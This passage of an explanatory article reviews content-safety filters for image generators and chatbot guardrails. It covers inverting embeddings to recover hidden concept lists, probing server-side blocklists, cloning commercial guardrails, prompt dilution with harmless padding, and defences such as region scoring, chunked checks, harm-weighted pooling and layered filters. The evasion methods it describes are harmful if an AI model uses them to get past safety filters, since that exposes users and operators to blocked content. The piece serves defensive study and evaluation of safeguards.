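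Many health questions begin with the same few phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of", which may partly explain the 47.4 percent. Elaasar and Lopes didn't test how often the inversion models could reproduce a text without its embedding, so it's unknown how much familiar phrasing contributed. They also didn't test CLIP or a concept list. Their results matter most for a prompt filter that stores whole sentences describing forbidden requests, since a dictionary attack alone would be unlikely to recover those.

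Inversion doesn't always require separate training for each encoder. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) applied one method to four text encoders, taking about 90 seconds per web passage. Its reconstructions were less exact, with word-overlap scores between 50 and 60 out of 100. In a test on company emails, GPT-4 judged that more than 80 percent of the reconstructions leaked information, though revealing anything at all about the email counted as a leak.

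Zhang and colleagues report that the method still worked after they added random noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01 to the embeddings. Noise of that size would already damage a filter like Stable Diffusion's. If a stored embedding has 768 numbers and a length of 1, adding the noise to each number increases the length to about

√(1 + 768 × 0.01²) ≈ 1.04

Every picture's score then falls by about 4 percent, which the developer can correct by lowering the thresholds. But each score also moves up or down by roughly 0.01, depending on the picture, and changing the thresholds can't correct that. Many pictures near a threshold would therefore switch between blocked and allowed. A correct guess at a concept would still score about 0.96, probably well above most wrong guesses.

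### What a server-side filter still reveals

Keeping the filter on a company's server protects the exact entries much better, because outsiders don't have the codes and see scores only if the company returns them. Outsiders can still submit requests and record which ones the service blocks. In *Failures in a Hybrid Content Blocking System*, Clayton (2005) examined a British internet provider's system for blocking websites with child sexual abuse images. The list was secret, but he found it straightforward to compile a list of illegal sites from the system's responses.

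A filter that looks for exact words gives no sign that a wrong guess was close. Someone guessing the list can still narrow the search, because people who write such lists tend to choose related words. Crandall, Zinn and colleagues (2007, *ConceptDoppler*) studied China's keyword filter for internet traffic. They started with 12 topics, ranked 942,033 terms from Chinese Wikipedia by how closely each was related to a topic, and tested the top 2,500 for each topic. They found 122 blocked terms. The two most productive topics each yielded more than a dozen, while 2,500 terms chosen at random included four. Testing one topic's terms took 3.5 hours on average.

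A search like this can confirm individual entries but can't show that the list is complete. Citizen Lab's *One App, Two Systems* (2016), an earlier study of WeChat, had to test a chosen sample of keywords by sending them through the app, because WeChat did its filtering on its servers. Such a test can't detect blocked words outside the sample.

An image filter that compares embeddings reveals even less about the wording of its list. If a service blocks pictures of bicycles, its list might contain "bicycle", "bike" or "cycling". Yes-or-no answers may never show which, but they do show that the service blocks bicycles, which is usually all an evader wants to know. Outsiders can also imitate a filter without learning its entries. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a copy on the answers of commercial chatbots. The copy matched the chatbots'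 safety rules at a rate above 0.92 and cost less than $85.

Limiting queries slows a search. At 100 requests a day, trying 10,000 words would take 100 days, but trying the 256 most likely would take only three. The same limit slows an honest auditor, who may need thousands of requests to estimate an error rate. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compared ten defences against copying a language model through its answers and found that their effectiveness varied from attack to attack. The study covered language models, not safety filters, but it suggests that a defence that stops one kind of probing may not stop another.

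Someone who runs an open model offline can't use a server-side filter. An app developer can connect to one, but then has to send another company every prompt or picture that needs checking.

### Trained classifiers and Latent Guard

A developer can also train a classifier on labelled examples instead of using a list, which leaves no stored phrases to recover. Anyone with a copy of the classifier can still learn what it blocks by running pictures through it. The developer, however, can no longer read the rules and has to retrain the classifier to add a subject.

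Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024) proposed *Latent Guard*, a prompt filter that is trained but keeps an editable list of concepts. It adds a small trained layer on top of the CLIP text encoder that the image generator already uses. For each concept on the list, this layer computes an embedding of the prompt that gives more weight to the parts related to that concept. With the concept "bicycle" and the prompt "a man repairs his bike beside a lake", most of the weight should go to "bike". The filter blocks the prompt if any of these embeddings is close enough to the embedding of its concept.

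This design should reduce the effect of irrelevant words, although the main tests didn't include prompts padded with them. To train the layer, Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts about 578 harmful concepts, then rewrite each prompt to remove the concept and keep the rest. In the bicycle example, the harmless version might have the man repairing a clock. These pairs taught the layer to respond to the concept and not to the man or the lake. In tests where the unsafe prompts used synonyms, training without the harmless versions lowered the filter's score for ranking unsafe prompts above safe ones from 0.914 to 0.607 (0.5 is chance).

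Liu and colleagues then added 145 new concepts to the list without retraining. The table shows how often each type of filter correctly classified prompts about them. Half the prompts were harmless, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. For the last column, the researchers replaced the concept with text that an algorithm had chosen to produce nearly the same embedding.

| Filter | Prompt names the concept | Prompt uses a synonym | Prompt uses adversarial text |
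|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary CLIP similarity | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

The word list did best when a prompt contained the listed word but no better than guessing when it didn't. The language model, which used no list, handled adversarial text better than Latent Guard but took 0.383 seconds per prompt, while Latent Guard added about a thousandth of a second with 578 concepts.

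Latent Guard was less accurate on prompts from two existing collections, at 79.4 and 70.1 percent, even though Liu and colleagues adjusted the threshold for each. A plain safe-or-unsafe classifier trained on the same data scored 73.7 and 65.4 percent, so the concept list seems to have helped with unfamiliar prompts. Removing half the concepts lowered Latent Guard's accuracy to 60.0 and 62.9 percent, which confirms that the filter relies on its list and means that an operator needs a long one. All these figures come from Latent Guard's developers, and no independent evaluation seems to have followed. A newer monitor for language models has the same name but uses a different method.

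Latent Guard doesn't make its list secret, because someone with the trained layer and the stored concept embeddings could encode guesses and look for exact matches, as Rando and colleagues did with the 2022 filter. Its advantage is that operators can write their own lists, keep them on their own servers and change them when an entry causes problems. In principle, an operator could also edit the 2022 filter by encoding a new phrase and choosing a threshold for it, but an operator who couldn't read the existing entries had no good way to decide what to change.

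### The dispute over openness

Stable Diffusion's developers said they had encoded the list to spare users explicit words. They could have done this without keeping the list secret, by putting the words in a separate file that auditors could open, with a content warning for casual readers. The reason given in the model's published description was instead the one natolambert had proposed, to hinder reverse-engineering.

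Rando and colleagues accepted that limiting exposure was a valid aim but thought the harm from secrecy outweighed it. They appealed to a principle from Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. By the same reasoning, a safety filter shouldn't depend on keeping its contents secret.

Unlike a cipher key, which can be random and which its owner can replace after a leak, a concept list has to follow the content policy. A service that must block bicycles can't switch to another subject because someone has found the word. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason not to rely on a hidden list, but it doesn't prove that hiding one never helps.

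A stronger argument for openness in this case is that application developers need to know what a filter covers. A developer who put the 2022 filter into an app couldn't tell from its documentation that it ignored violence, and so had no reason to add another safeguard. Rando and colleagues also argued that documentation lets outsiders improve a filter or adapt it to their own product.

They also worried that someone could use hidden concepts for censorship, and noted that OpenAI's secrecy about the concepts blocked in DALL·E had raised the same concern. The Chinese keyword filter shows how much a hidden list can block. Crandall and colleagues found that it blocked "conversion rate" and the name of a German state, North Rhine-Westphalia. The state's Chinese name ends in two characters that the censors had probably blocked to catch disguised spellings of Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement.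 Political censorship was part of that system's purpose, so its list is weak evidence of what an image generator's list is likely to contain. Copilot's list, which mixed political words with insults, is a closer comparison.

Withholding entries makes most sense when an entry is harmful in itself. The list in Clayton's study would have worked as a directory of illegal websites. A filter meant to prevent fake sexual pictures of particular people might contain their names, and publishing them could draw attention to the victims. Secrecy can also make exact-word filters harder to evade. Crandall and colleagues, who wanted to monitor China's list publicly, described several ways around the filter that work only if the blocked words are known. Even if a research team can recover a hidden list, secrecy may still stop a casual user, and the operator of a server may notice someone making thousands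 of guesses.

These reasons were weak for the 2022 filter. Its entries named no victims and pointed to no illegal material, and knowing them helped little in evading the filter.

### Publishing some of the details

A developer can publish some details of a filter and keep others secret. The risk of disclosure depends on the kind of information and the kind of filter.

| Information | Main use | Risk of publishing it |
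|---|---|---|
| Categories the filter covers and leaves out | Deciding which other safeguards an app needs | Low, because a few test requests reveal much the same |
| Error rates for each category and for different groups of people | Choosing thresholds and finding unfair blocking | Fairly low, though weak categories may attract misuse |
| Known kinds of failure, such as small objects in busy scenes | Planning tests and repairs | Moderate until a repair is available |
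| Exact entries in a word filter | Checking for overblocking and censorship | High, because users can choose unlisted synonyms |
| Exact entries in an image filter | Explaining individual blocks | Usually low, unless an entry identifies a victim or is a code word |

Rando and colleagues recommended a public, regularly updated record of known failures, like the CVE catalogue of software flaws. They also wanted developers to name a contact for reporting new ones. A developer could then fix a flaw before announcing it. But some weaknesses, including prompt dilution, come from a filter's basic design and may take a long time to fix. App operators need to know about these in the meantime, and a developer can describe the kind of failure without publishing prompts that cause it.

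Early access for researchers can help only if it includes the filter. Stability AI announced a controlled release of Stable Diffusion for researchers 12 days before the public release, but the developers didn't add the filter until three days before the public one, so outsiders had very little time to find its flaws.

If a developer publishes only categories, readers can't tell whether a label such as "hateful content" covers a slur or the name of a country. Error rates would reveal this problem only if the developer tested harmless uses of the country's name. A better check is to let independent auditors read the full list in confidence and test for such cases.

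The auditors also need to know that they have received the real list, and a cryptographic hash can help. The developer can combine the complete list with a long random number, publish the hash of the result, and later give the auditors both the list and the number. If the auditors calculate the same hash, they have the list the developer committed to. Outsiders can't test guesses against the hash without the random number, which can stay secret because the filter never needs it, unlike the salt in a downloaded filter. The auditors would still have to check that the service uses this list. For an embedding filter, they would encode the entries and compare them with the stored codes.

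Only the exact entries could explain to users of the 2022 filter why it blocked images like the swimming-pool pictures, so even a good summary would not have been enough. Hiding the entries gave so little protection that the developers would have done better to publish the whole list.

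## Making a filter find a small unsafe part

Prompt dilution works on filters that give a single score to a whole picture or prompt. In 2022, Rando and colleagues suggested two repairs for Stable Diffusion's filter but tested neither. The filter's developers could divide each picture into parts and check every part, or retrain CLIP so that explicit content counts for more in a picture's embedding. Researchers have since built systems that check pictures part by part, but almost all direct tests against dilution have been on filters that read text.

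### Scoring a picture region by region

A filter that scores several regions needs a pooling rule to combine the scores into one, and the choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose the road-safety charity divides a street scene into a three-by-three grid, and a bicycle fills 60 percent of one tile, or about 7 percent of the picture. The table applies the toy model of dilution, in which a bicycle alone scores 0.24, the street scores 0.14 and the threshold is 0.19.

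| Scoring method | Bicycle inside one tile | Bicycle split equally between four tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.147: passes | 0.147: passes |
| Mean of nine tiles | 0.147: passes | 0.147: passes |
| Maximum of nine tiles | 0.200: blocked | 0.155: passes |
| Maximum of overlapping tiles | 0.200: blocked | 0.200: blocked |

Averaging the tile scores brings the dilution back, because the eight tiles of street outweigh the one with the bicycle. The maximum is the score of the bicycle tile alone, so filling the other eight with market stalls and pigeons would not lower it.

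Other detail in a tile still dilutes that tile's score. In this model, the filter misses any bicycle that fills less than half of a tile, so the grid reduces the smallest detectable bicycle from half of the picture to about one-eighteenth. A finer grid would catch smaller ones.

Cropping also preserves detail that the encoder would otherwise lose. If the encoder shrinks a picture from 1,024 pixels wide to 224, a bicycle 100 pixels wide ends up 22 pixels wide. If the encoder instead receives a tile a third as wide as the picture, the bicycle ends up 66 pixels wide.

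The last column of the table shows the weakness of a fixed grid. If a bicycle lies across a corner where four tiles meet, each tile contains only a quarter of it. Overlapping tiles solve this. If each tile starts half a tile's width after the previous one, any object up to half a tile wide and half a tile high fits completely inside at least one tile. The encoder then has to process 25 tiles instead of nine.

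### More regions, more false alarms

Every region, like every extra entry on a concept list, is another chance to block a harmless picture. If each of n regions has an independent probability f of a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If f, the false alarm rate for a single crop, is 1 percent and errors are independent, a filter that checks ten regions will wrongly flag 9.6 percent of safe pictures (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and one that checks 25 will wrongly flag 22 percent. The true rate is probably lower because whatever confuses the encoder in one region often appears in the next, especially when regions overlap. An operator therefore has to measure false alarms on whole pictures, since the single-crop rate isn't enough to calculate them.

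The charity could compensate by raising its threshold. To keep the overall rate at 1 percent with ten independent regions, each region's rate must fall to about 0.1 percent. If that meant raising the threshold from 0.19 to 0.22, a bicycle would have to fill 80 percent of a tile instead of 50 percent, and the charity would lose part of what it gained by cropping. Stable Diffusion's developers chose the old thresholds for complete pictures, and crops of sky or pavement may score differently, so the charity would need new thresholds in any case.

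Alternatively, a slower and more accurate model could review only the pictures flagged by the region check. It would process just 9.6 percent of harmless pictures, and if it wrongly confirmed one in ten of those, the overall false-positive rate would fall to just under 1 percent. But it would also release some forbidden pictures that the first check caught. If each stage catches 95 percent of forbidden pictures and their errors are independent, the two together catch about 90 percent.

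### Retraining the encoder instead

A retrained encoder would keep the single score but give the bicycle more weight in it. In the toy model, multiplying the weight of unsafe content by w changes a bicycle's share of the embedding from a to

wa / (wa + 1 − a)

The filter misses the bicycle when this value is below a half, which happens when a is below 1 / (1 + w). Raising w from 1 to 4 lowers the limit on a from half of the embedding to a fifth. Dilution becomes harder but remains possible, because enough street will still outweigh the bicycle.

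The advantage of retraining is that the filter still encodes each picture only once. However, the developer has to decide in advance which content to give extra weight, and has to encode the concept list again if the text encoder changes too. No weighting can recover a bicycle that disappeared when the program shrank the picture.

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* presents a retrained encoder of this kind. Its tests included 442 unsafe pictures from various websites and a comparison with Stable Diffusion's method, which measures distance to 17 concepts. The pictures weren't chosen to vary in how much of each was unsafe, so the comparison can't show whether retraining reduces dilution.

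### Pictures that are unsafe only as a whole

Some pictures break a rule only through the combination of things they show. If the charity allows bicycles and snow but forbids cycling in snow, a tile showing only a bicycle passes the filter, and so does a tile showing only snow. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person, a medicine bottle and some white powder, which together suggest drug use although each is innocent by itself. A filter that checks regions therefore still needs to check the whole picture.

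Crops can also make harmless things look suspicious. *VModA*, the moderation system that zooms in on parts of a picture, uses a vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words. When VModA's developers gave such a model an isolated crop, the answers often included guesses about what lay outside the frame.

The system shows the model each crop in context. One program names the objects in the picture and another draws a box around each. The system then places an enlarged copy of each boxed region beside the full picture, with lines connecting the two, and asks the model whether the enlarged part breaks a given rule. It also checks the whole picture and any text in it. If none of these checks finds a violation, the system has the model describe the objects, then what is happening, then any implied meaning, and checks those descriptions too. It flags the picture if any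 check finds a violation.

This applies the maximum rule to several kinds of check, and it takes a lot of computation. *VModA* puts each question about the whole picture or a region to the model ten times and merges the answers, because the model sometimes refuses to discuss unsafe content. A picture with five regions therefore needs 60 answers before the descriptions begin. The system can stop early when it finds a violation, but harmless pictures, which make up most of the traffic on an ordinary service, have to go through every step.

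### The segmentation pipeline

Hang and colleagues divided pictures along the outlines of objects instead of into tiles. Their system uses SAM, a model that outlines the objects in a picture without naming them. The system merges outlines that overlap heavily and keeps the highest-ranked ones. For each remaining region, it makes one copy of the picture with the region blacked out and another with everything else blacked out. It asks a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whether each copy contains harmful content, and scores the copy by how much more likely the model is to answer "yes" than "no". It then combines the scores into a map of the picture's harmful parts.

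The dataset contains 790 pictures of illegal activity, sexual content, violence and extremism. People outlined every element that made each picture harmful. An element is a single object or area, so one picture can contain several. The reported results come from a random sample of 100 pictures, which human experts assessed.

| Method | Harmful elements found (recall) | Marked regions that were harmful (precision) |
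|---|---|---|
| Segmentation pipeline | 85.8% | 78.1% |
| Asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B directly for boxes | 59.4% | 98.4% |
| LISA, a model that outlines what a user describes | 54.8% | 87.0% |

LISA did poorly partly because it outlines only one region per request. Hang and colleagues also tried two methods meant to show which parts of a picture influenced the model's answer. Grad-CAM highlighted too much harmless material to be useful, and the model's attention weights did not meaningfully explain the answer.

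The gain over direct questioning is probably smaller than it looks, because boxes were scored more strictly than maps. The pipeline got credit for an element if its map covered at least half of that element. A box counted only if its overlap with the element's own box was more than half of the total area the two boxes covered. A huge box around a small object would fail, while a map covering the same area would pass.

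A filter that only has to block or allow a picture also doesn't need to find every harmful element. Direct questioning marked some region in 89 percent of the harmful pictures, which would usually be enough to block them. The pipeline's main advantage is in showing a human moderator what is wrong or blurring it. The comparison did not include Stable Diffusion's filter or any other classifier that gives one verdict on a whole picture.

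On 100 harmless photographs from ImageNet, the pipeline raised one false alarm, over a pistol. With a sample this small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 5 percent. ImageNet photographs are also a fairly easy test, since few contain anything resembling forbidden content.

Removing the merging and ranking step raised the number of regions per picture from 1–5 to 30–50 and lowered recall by 19 percent. The model often can't recognize a fragment of an object, so dividing a picture very finely can hide unsafe content as well as reveal it. Keeping only the highest-scoring region lowered recall by 45 percent. However, this test counted every element in a picture, and one region rarely covers them all, so the result isn't evidence against the maximum rule.

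The adversarial tests used slight changes to pixels. When the changes targeted SAM, the share of harmful elements it outlined cleanly fell by 49 percent, but precision fell by only 9 percent and recall rose slightly. Changes aimed at the vision-language model caused no loss, apparently because blacking out and resizing parts of the picture disrupted the changes. These results support the claim that attacks cause a loss of at most 10 percent, but each attack targeted only one component. Changes optimised against the complete pipeline might cause a larger loss.

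None of this tested dilution, and two features of the pipeline could leave it open to dilution. First, the ranking favours large regions, so a small bicycle in a busy street might never reach the vision-language model as a region of its own. (The ranking is also supposed to favour regions near the centre, but the printed formula uses the distance from the centre and would do the reverse.) Second, the last step multiplies the whole map by the model's score for the uncropped picture, so if the model misses the bicycle in the full street scene, the resulting low score also lowers the bicycle's score.

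Speed is another limit. The vision-language model takes one to two seconds per region on a professional graphics card, and Hang and colleagues typically scored about ten regions per picture. At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, that would require roughly 66,000 to 132,000 such cards running continuously. Processing regions in batches would reduce the number, but a large service would more plausibly run this kind of check only on pictures that a faster filter had already flagged.

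### Splitting a message into segments

Spam researchers tried the same idea on text well before these image systems. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, treated each email as a bag of segments. The email is spam if at least one segment is spam, and legitimate only if every segment is. If segment j has a probability pⱼ of being spam, the probability for the whole message is

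P(spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This is the false-alarm formula again, with a different probability for each segment. For a message with one segment at 0.9 and two at 0.05, the mean is 0.33, but the formula gives 0.91. Extra segments can't lower the result, and even harmless ones raise it slightly. These increases add up, so ten segments at 0.05 give 0.40.

The training data labelled whole messages, not segments, so the filter had to learn from those labels which kinds of segment indicated spam. Jorgensen and colleagues used 36,674 emails sorted by date, training on one batch and testing on the next. They inserted up to 500 good words into half of the spam messages in each test. The table gives recall at the threshold where 90 percent of blocked messages were spam.

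| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Segments sorted by how suspicious each word is | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Message cut in half | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Logistic regression on the whole message | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Naive Bayes on the whole message | 0.984 | 0.500 |

Only half of the spam was padded, so a filter that caught all of the unpadded spam and none of the padded spam would have a recall of about 0.5. Logistic regression did little better than that. It is the fairest comparison because the segment filters also used it within each message.

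The filter's success depended mostly on how it divided the message. The most successful version sorted suspicious, neutral and innocent words into three separate segments, wherever they appeared in the message. Good words therefore went into the innocent segment and could not offset the suspicious one. Cutting the message in half helped less, and that version's recall dropped further, to 0.506, when Jorgensen and colleagues scattered the good words through the message instead of adding them at the end. A fixed grid has the same weakness when the bicycle lies across the corner where four tiles meet.

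Innocent words are still useful evidence, though. When the filter discarded the neutral and innocent segments, padding had no effect on it, but its recall never rose above 0.757. Against a sender who knew exactly which words the filter used and added every good one, the best version's recall fell to 0.743 and its precision to 0.772. The researchers considered all their filters defeated in that case, but noted that a real sender would be unlikely to know so much.

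### Checking long texts in chunks

Chen and colleagues, who measured dilution in chatbot filters for LongGuard, tested two remedies that require no retraining. Chunked detection divides a text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, runs the filter on each and flags the text if any piece is unsafe. Attention-head sharpening adjusts some of the filter's attention heads, the components that determine which words influence one another. A few of these heads already concentrate on unsafe text, and sharpening makes them concentrate more strongly on whatever they already attend to most.

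In an earlier experiment, the researchers increased these heads' attention to the unsafe text, and recall rose by up to 6.4 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing.

The best settings depended on the text's length and on whether it was a user's request or a chatbot's answer, so Chen and colleagues chose settings for each case on one part of their data and tested them on another. The remedy applies only if the filter first checks the whole text and finds nothing unsafe. Across six filters, the average F1 score (out of 100) rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with chunks and to 76.4 with sharpening. Between the shortest and longest texts, the score fell by 42.5 points without a remedy and by 5.6 points with chunks.

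This is the strongest direct evidence that checking parts counteracts dilution, but an operator would also need the false-positive rate to interpret the F1 scores. About 58 percent of the texts were unsafe, so a filter that flagged everything would have had an F1 score of 73. On the longest texts, the average score with chunks was 79.4. A filter could reach that score by catching 70 percent of unsafe texts and wrongly flagging about 9 percent of safe ones, or by catching 90 percent of unsafe texts and wrongly flagging about half of the safe ones.

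Splitting texts into chunks also raised average recall from 65.0 to 81.3 percent in a separate test, in which harmful instructions were placed among harmless text written by a language model. The chunk settings had been chosen on the Wikipedia-padded texts, so the method works on more than one kind of filler. The benefit depended heavily on the filter. Over five tests, two versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron guard improved by an average of 40 points each, while PolyGuard, which already worked well on long texts, did not improve.

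Chunking takes more compute than sharpening, which adds little to an ordinary reading. If a text seems safe on the first reading, the filter reads it again in chunks, each with its own copy of the filter's instructions. A text of 32,768 words makes 128 chunks of 256 words. A chunk boundary can also separate two sentences that are harmful only together, so the initial reading of the whole text is worth keeping.

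### Weighting each word by its harm score

A filter can also keep a single reading of the text and change only how it pools the scores. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, used a detector that reads a language model's internal activity as the model processes a prompt. The detector gives each token a harm score, and originally averaged them. Their alternative, harm-weighted pooling, is

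S = Σ wₜsₜ, where wₜ = exp(τsₜ) / Σ exp(τsᵤ)

Here sₜ is the score of token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens u. The weights add up to 1, and tokens with higher scores get larger weights. The setting τ controls how much larger. At τ = 0, all weights are equal and S is the mean score, while a very large τ makes S almost equal to the maximum score.

In this invented example, the word "bicycle" scores 6, every neutral token scores −2 and τ is 1.

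| Neutral tokens added | Mean | Harm-weighted | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 10 | −1.27 | 5.97 | 6.00 |
| 100 | −1.92 | 5.74 | 6.00 |
| 1,000 | −1.99 | 3.99 | 6.00 |

The padding makes the mean useless almost immediately but takes a long time to affect the harm-weighted score. Bosco and Srinivasan call their rule "dilution-invariant by construction", which is slightly too strong, since a thousand tokens with tiny weights eventually add up. In their data, the gap between harmful and neutral tokens was wide enough that this didn't matter. The score stayed at 57, against a threshold of 6, even with 256 harmless sentences added.

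The original detector had failed much sooner, catching 81 percent of harmful prompts after four added sentences and 6 percent after eight. Much of this failure was due to its threshold of 0. Padding lowered the average score of harmful prompts from 7.86 to −3.8, but ordinary harmless prompts scored about −24. When the researchers lowered the threshold to −18, where 1 percent of harmless prompts triggered the detector, it caught every padded prompt, even though it still used the mean.

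The reason is that padding can lower a mean only so far. If m harmful tokens average H and n padding tokens average F, the mean is

(mH + nF) / (m + n)

If H is higher than F, this approaches F as n grows but never falls below it. The padding in this test averaged near 0, so no amount of it could push a prompt below the new threshold of −18.

If the padding by itself scores near 0, a harmless request with the same sentences added would probably exceed −18 as well. At 256 sentences, the recalibrated detector may therefore have been responding mainly to the padding. The 1 percent false-positive rate applies to the harmless prompts used for calibration, so it is weak evidence about long ones. Harm-weighted pooling is more likely to have detected the request itself, since its score barely changed as the padding grew. It also resists padding chosen for especially low scores, which could pull a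 mean below any threshold.

Taking the plain maximum may work as well as harm-weighted pooling. In a further test, both methods caught every prompt when an algorithm had chosen the added text to lower the mean. Bosco and Srinivasan note that a detector for Google's Gemini models already uses the maximum to stop long harmless text from hiding a short harmful passage. However, they only tested padding placed after the request. A model that processes text from left to right scores the request before it reaches that padding, so padding placed before the request could have a different effect.

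An image filter could pool the scores of an image's regions in the same way, but τ would have to suit their scale. With one region at 0.24 and nine at 0.14, a τ of 1 gives 0.151, barely above the mean of 0.150, while a τ of 50 gives 0.234.

### Object detectors and models that reason about the whole picture

Some image filters search directly for particular objects. NudeNet, for example, locates specific body parts. *SafeVision* (2025) compared its own system with detectors of this kind, including two that search for weapons. It counted a picture as unsafe if one of these two, built on a fast object-detection model, found any weapon. This is again the maximum rule, and it would treat a chef's knife in a kitchen the same way as a knife in a fight.

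A detector trained to locate objects should be less affected by irrelevant surroundings than a single CLIP score is. It can still miss objects that are too small, and NudeNet was one of the classifiers whose accuracy generally fell in UnsafeBench's grid test. A detector also finds only what its developers trained it to find. *KidsNanny* (2026), which combines object detection with a reasoning model, notes that NudeNet is limited to nudity.

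Vision-language models can apply a written policy to the whole scene, so they have a better chance of distinguishing the kitchen from the fight. They are slower, and their coverage also has gaps. According to *KidsNanny*, LlavaGuard, which covers more than ten categories of harm, takes over four seconds per image. ShieldGemma 2, a smaller model from Google, covers sexual, violent and dangerous content, but its developers excluded pictures that are unsafe only because of the text in them.

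*VModA*'s accuracy depends on the model doing the reasoning. On 2,000 pictures, half of them pornographic, it scored 98.5 percent with GPT-4o and 90.2 percent with LLaVA, an older open model. Microsoft's commercial classifier scored 95.2 percent. *VModA*'s lead was much larger on pictures of school bullying, where it scored 95.0 percent with GPT-4o and the best commercial service scored 40.7 percent. But every picture in that test showed bullying, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. The commercial services also applied their general categories for violence, while *VModA* received a rule written for bullying.

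These tests compared complete systems on fixed collections of pictures, so they don't measure resistance to dilution. For text, researchers have tested the segment-based spam filter, LongGuard's two remedies and harm-weighted pooling with increasing amounts of harmless material. An equivalent test for images would add more and more objects to the scene around the same bicycle. It would also run the filter on each scene without the bicycle, because a filter that checks every object in a crowded market has many more chances to raise a false alarm.

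## Combining filters and testing them in deployed services

Checking a picture region by region helps a filter find small bicycles, but it will still miss some. Large services therefore combine several safeguards, hoping that one catches what another missed. This helps less if the safeguards tend to miss the same things.

### When two filters miss the same pictures

Suppose the road-safety charity puts a prompt filter in front of its output filter, and each misses 10 percent of the requests that would produce a bicycle. If their errors are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent. If they fail on exactly the same requests, both miss 10 percent and the extra filter adds nothing. For filters with miss rates p and q,

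share missed by both = pq + ρ√(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With p and q both at 0.1, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

Two filters can be correlated even if they have nothing in common except that they find the same requests hard. Say one request in ten is for a small bicycle in a busy street, and each filter misses 55 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Each filter still misses 10 percent overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

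0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25 percent

That is a correlation of only 0.25, but it more than triples the failures, and 93 percent of them are busy streets.

By contrast, two filters together produce the fewest false positives when they wrongly block the same harmless requests, as with extra concepts on a list.

### OpenAI's figures for two layers

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives enough detail to check how independent two deployed filter layers are. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images, generated the images, and had a grading model judge each one ten times. For every image that broke its policies, OpenAI recorded whether the prompt layer and the image layer would each have caught it. In thinking mode, the system reasons and uses tools before generating an image. The last row of the table is calculated from the others.

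| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 | 464 |
| Missed by the image layer | 12.7% | 23.1% |
| Missed by the prompt layer | 22.8% | 52.2% |
| Missed by both | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Missed by both if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |

The two layers' misses were close to independent. In instant mode, both layers missed the same 27 images, compared with about 20 expected if they were independent, a difference that is borderline for chance to explain. In thinking mode, both missed the same 58, compared with 56 expected.

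However, the test counts only images that the grading model flagged as breaking policy. The image layer is also a reasoning model, so the two may miss the same violations. If both miss a small object in a crowded picture, the picture counts as safe and the failure is left out of the table. Having people check a sample of the "safe" images would show how often this happens.

The thinking-mode figures also show why an operator can't multiply error rates from different tests. OpenAI trained this mode to turn a forbidden request into an acceptable picture, and 6.7 percent of its images broke policy, compared with 22.0 percent in instant mode. Multiplying 6.7 percent by instant mode's joint miss rate of 3.9 percent predicts that 0.26 percent of all images would be unsafe and undetected. The measured share was 0.84 percent, almost the same as instant mode's 0.87 percent. Most likely, the model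 stopped drawing pictures that the filters would have caught anyway but still drew ones that were harder to detect.

### Whether dilution defeats both layers

A long prompt for a crowded market scene gives the prompt filter more irrelevant text to process and produces a busier image for the output filter to check. If both filters compare a single CLIP embedding with a concept list, the added detail could lower both scores, as in the busy-street example. OpenAI's figures don't settle whether this happens, because the card doesn't include the length or detail of the test prompts, and OpenAI's image layer works quite differently from a CLIP comparison.

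An operator can reduce the risk by combining filters that fail for different reasons. The prompt filter could be a word list, for example, because padding doesn't affect it. Padding can also make the generator leave out the forbidden subject, and nobody seems to have measured how often a diluted prompt passes both kinds of filter and still produces that subject.

### Changing what the generator draws

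An operator can also make the generator itself less likely to draw a bicycle. In *Beyond the Safety Tax*, Meng, Dong and colleagues (2025) propose an add-on called SafePatch, which they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each drawing step, SafePatch adds a correction to the original network's prediction of the noise in the picture, without changing that network's weights.

SafePatch starts as a copy of part of the generator. It is trained on unsafe prompts, each paired with a safe picture that keeps everything in the prompt except the unsafe part. In the charity's version, a request for a man cycling beside a lake would be paired with a picture of a man walking beside a lake. Meng and colleagues also trained it on ordinary captioned photographs so that it would not interfere with harmless requests.

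They compared it with other safeguards on the real users' prompts collected in *Safe Latent Diffusion*. The table shows the share of pictures that automatic classifiers marked as unsafe.

| Safeguard | Sexual | Violence | Hate | All seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 32% | 23% | 27% |
| 2022 output filter | 8% | 28% | 18% | 21% |
| Cleaner training data (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 15% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
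| SAFEGEN, which retrains the generator | 7% | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| SafePatch | 5% | 8% | 12% | 7% |

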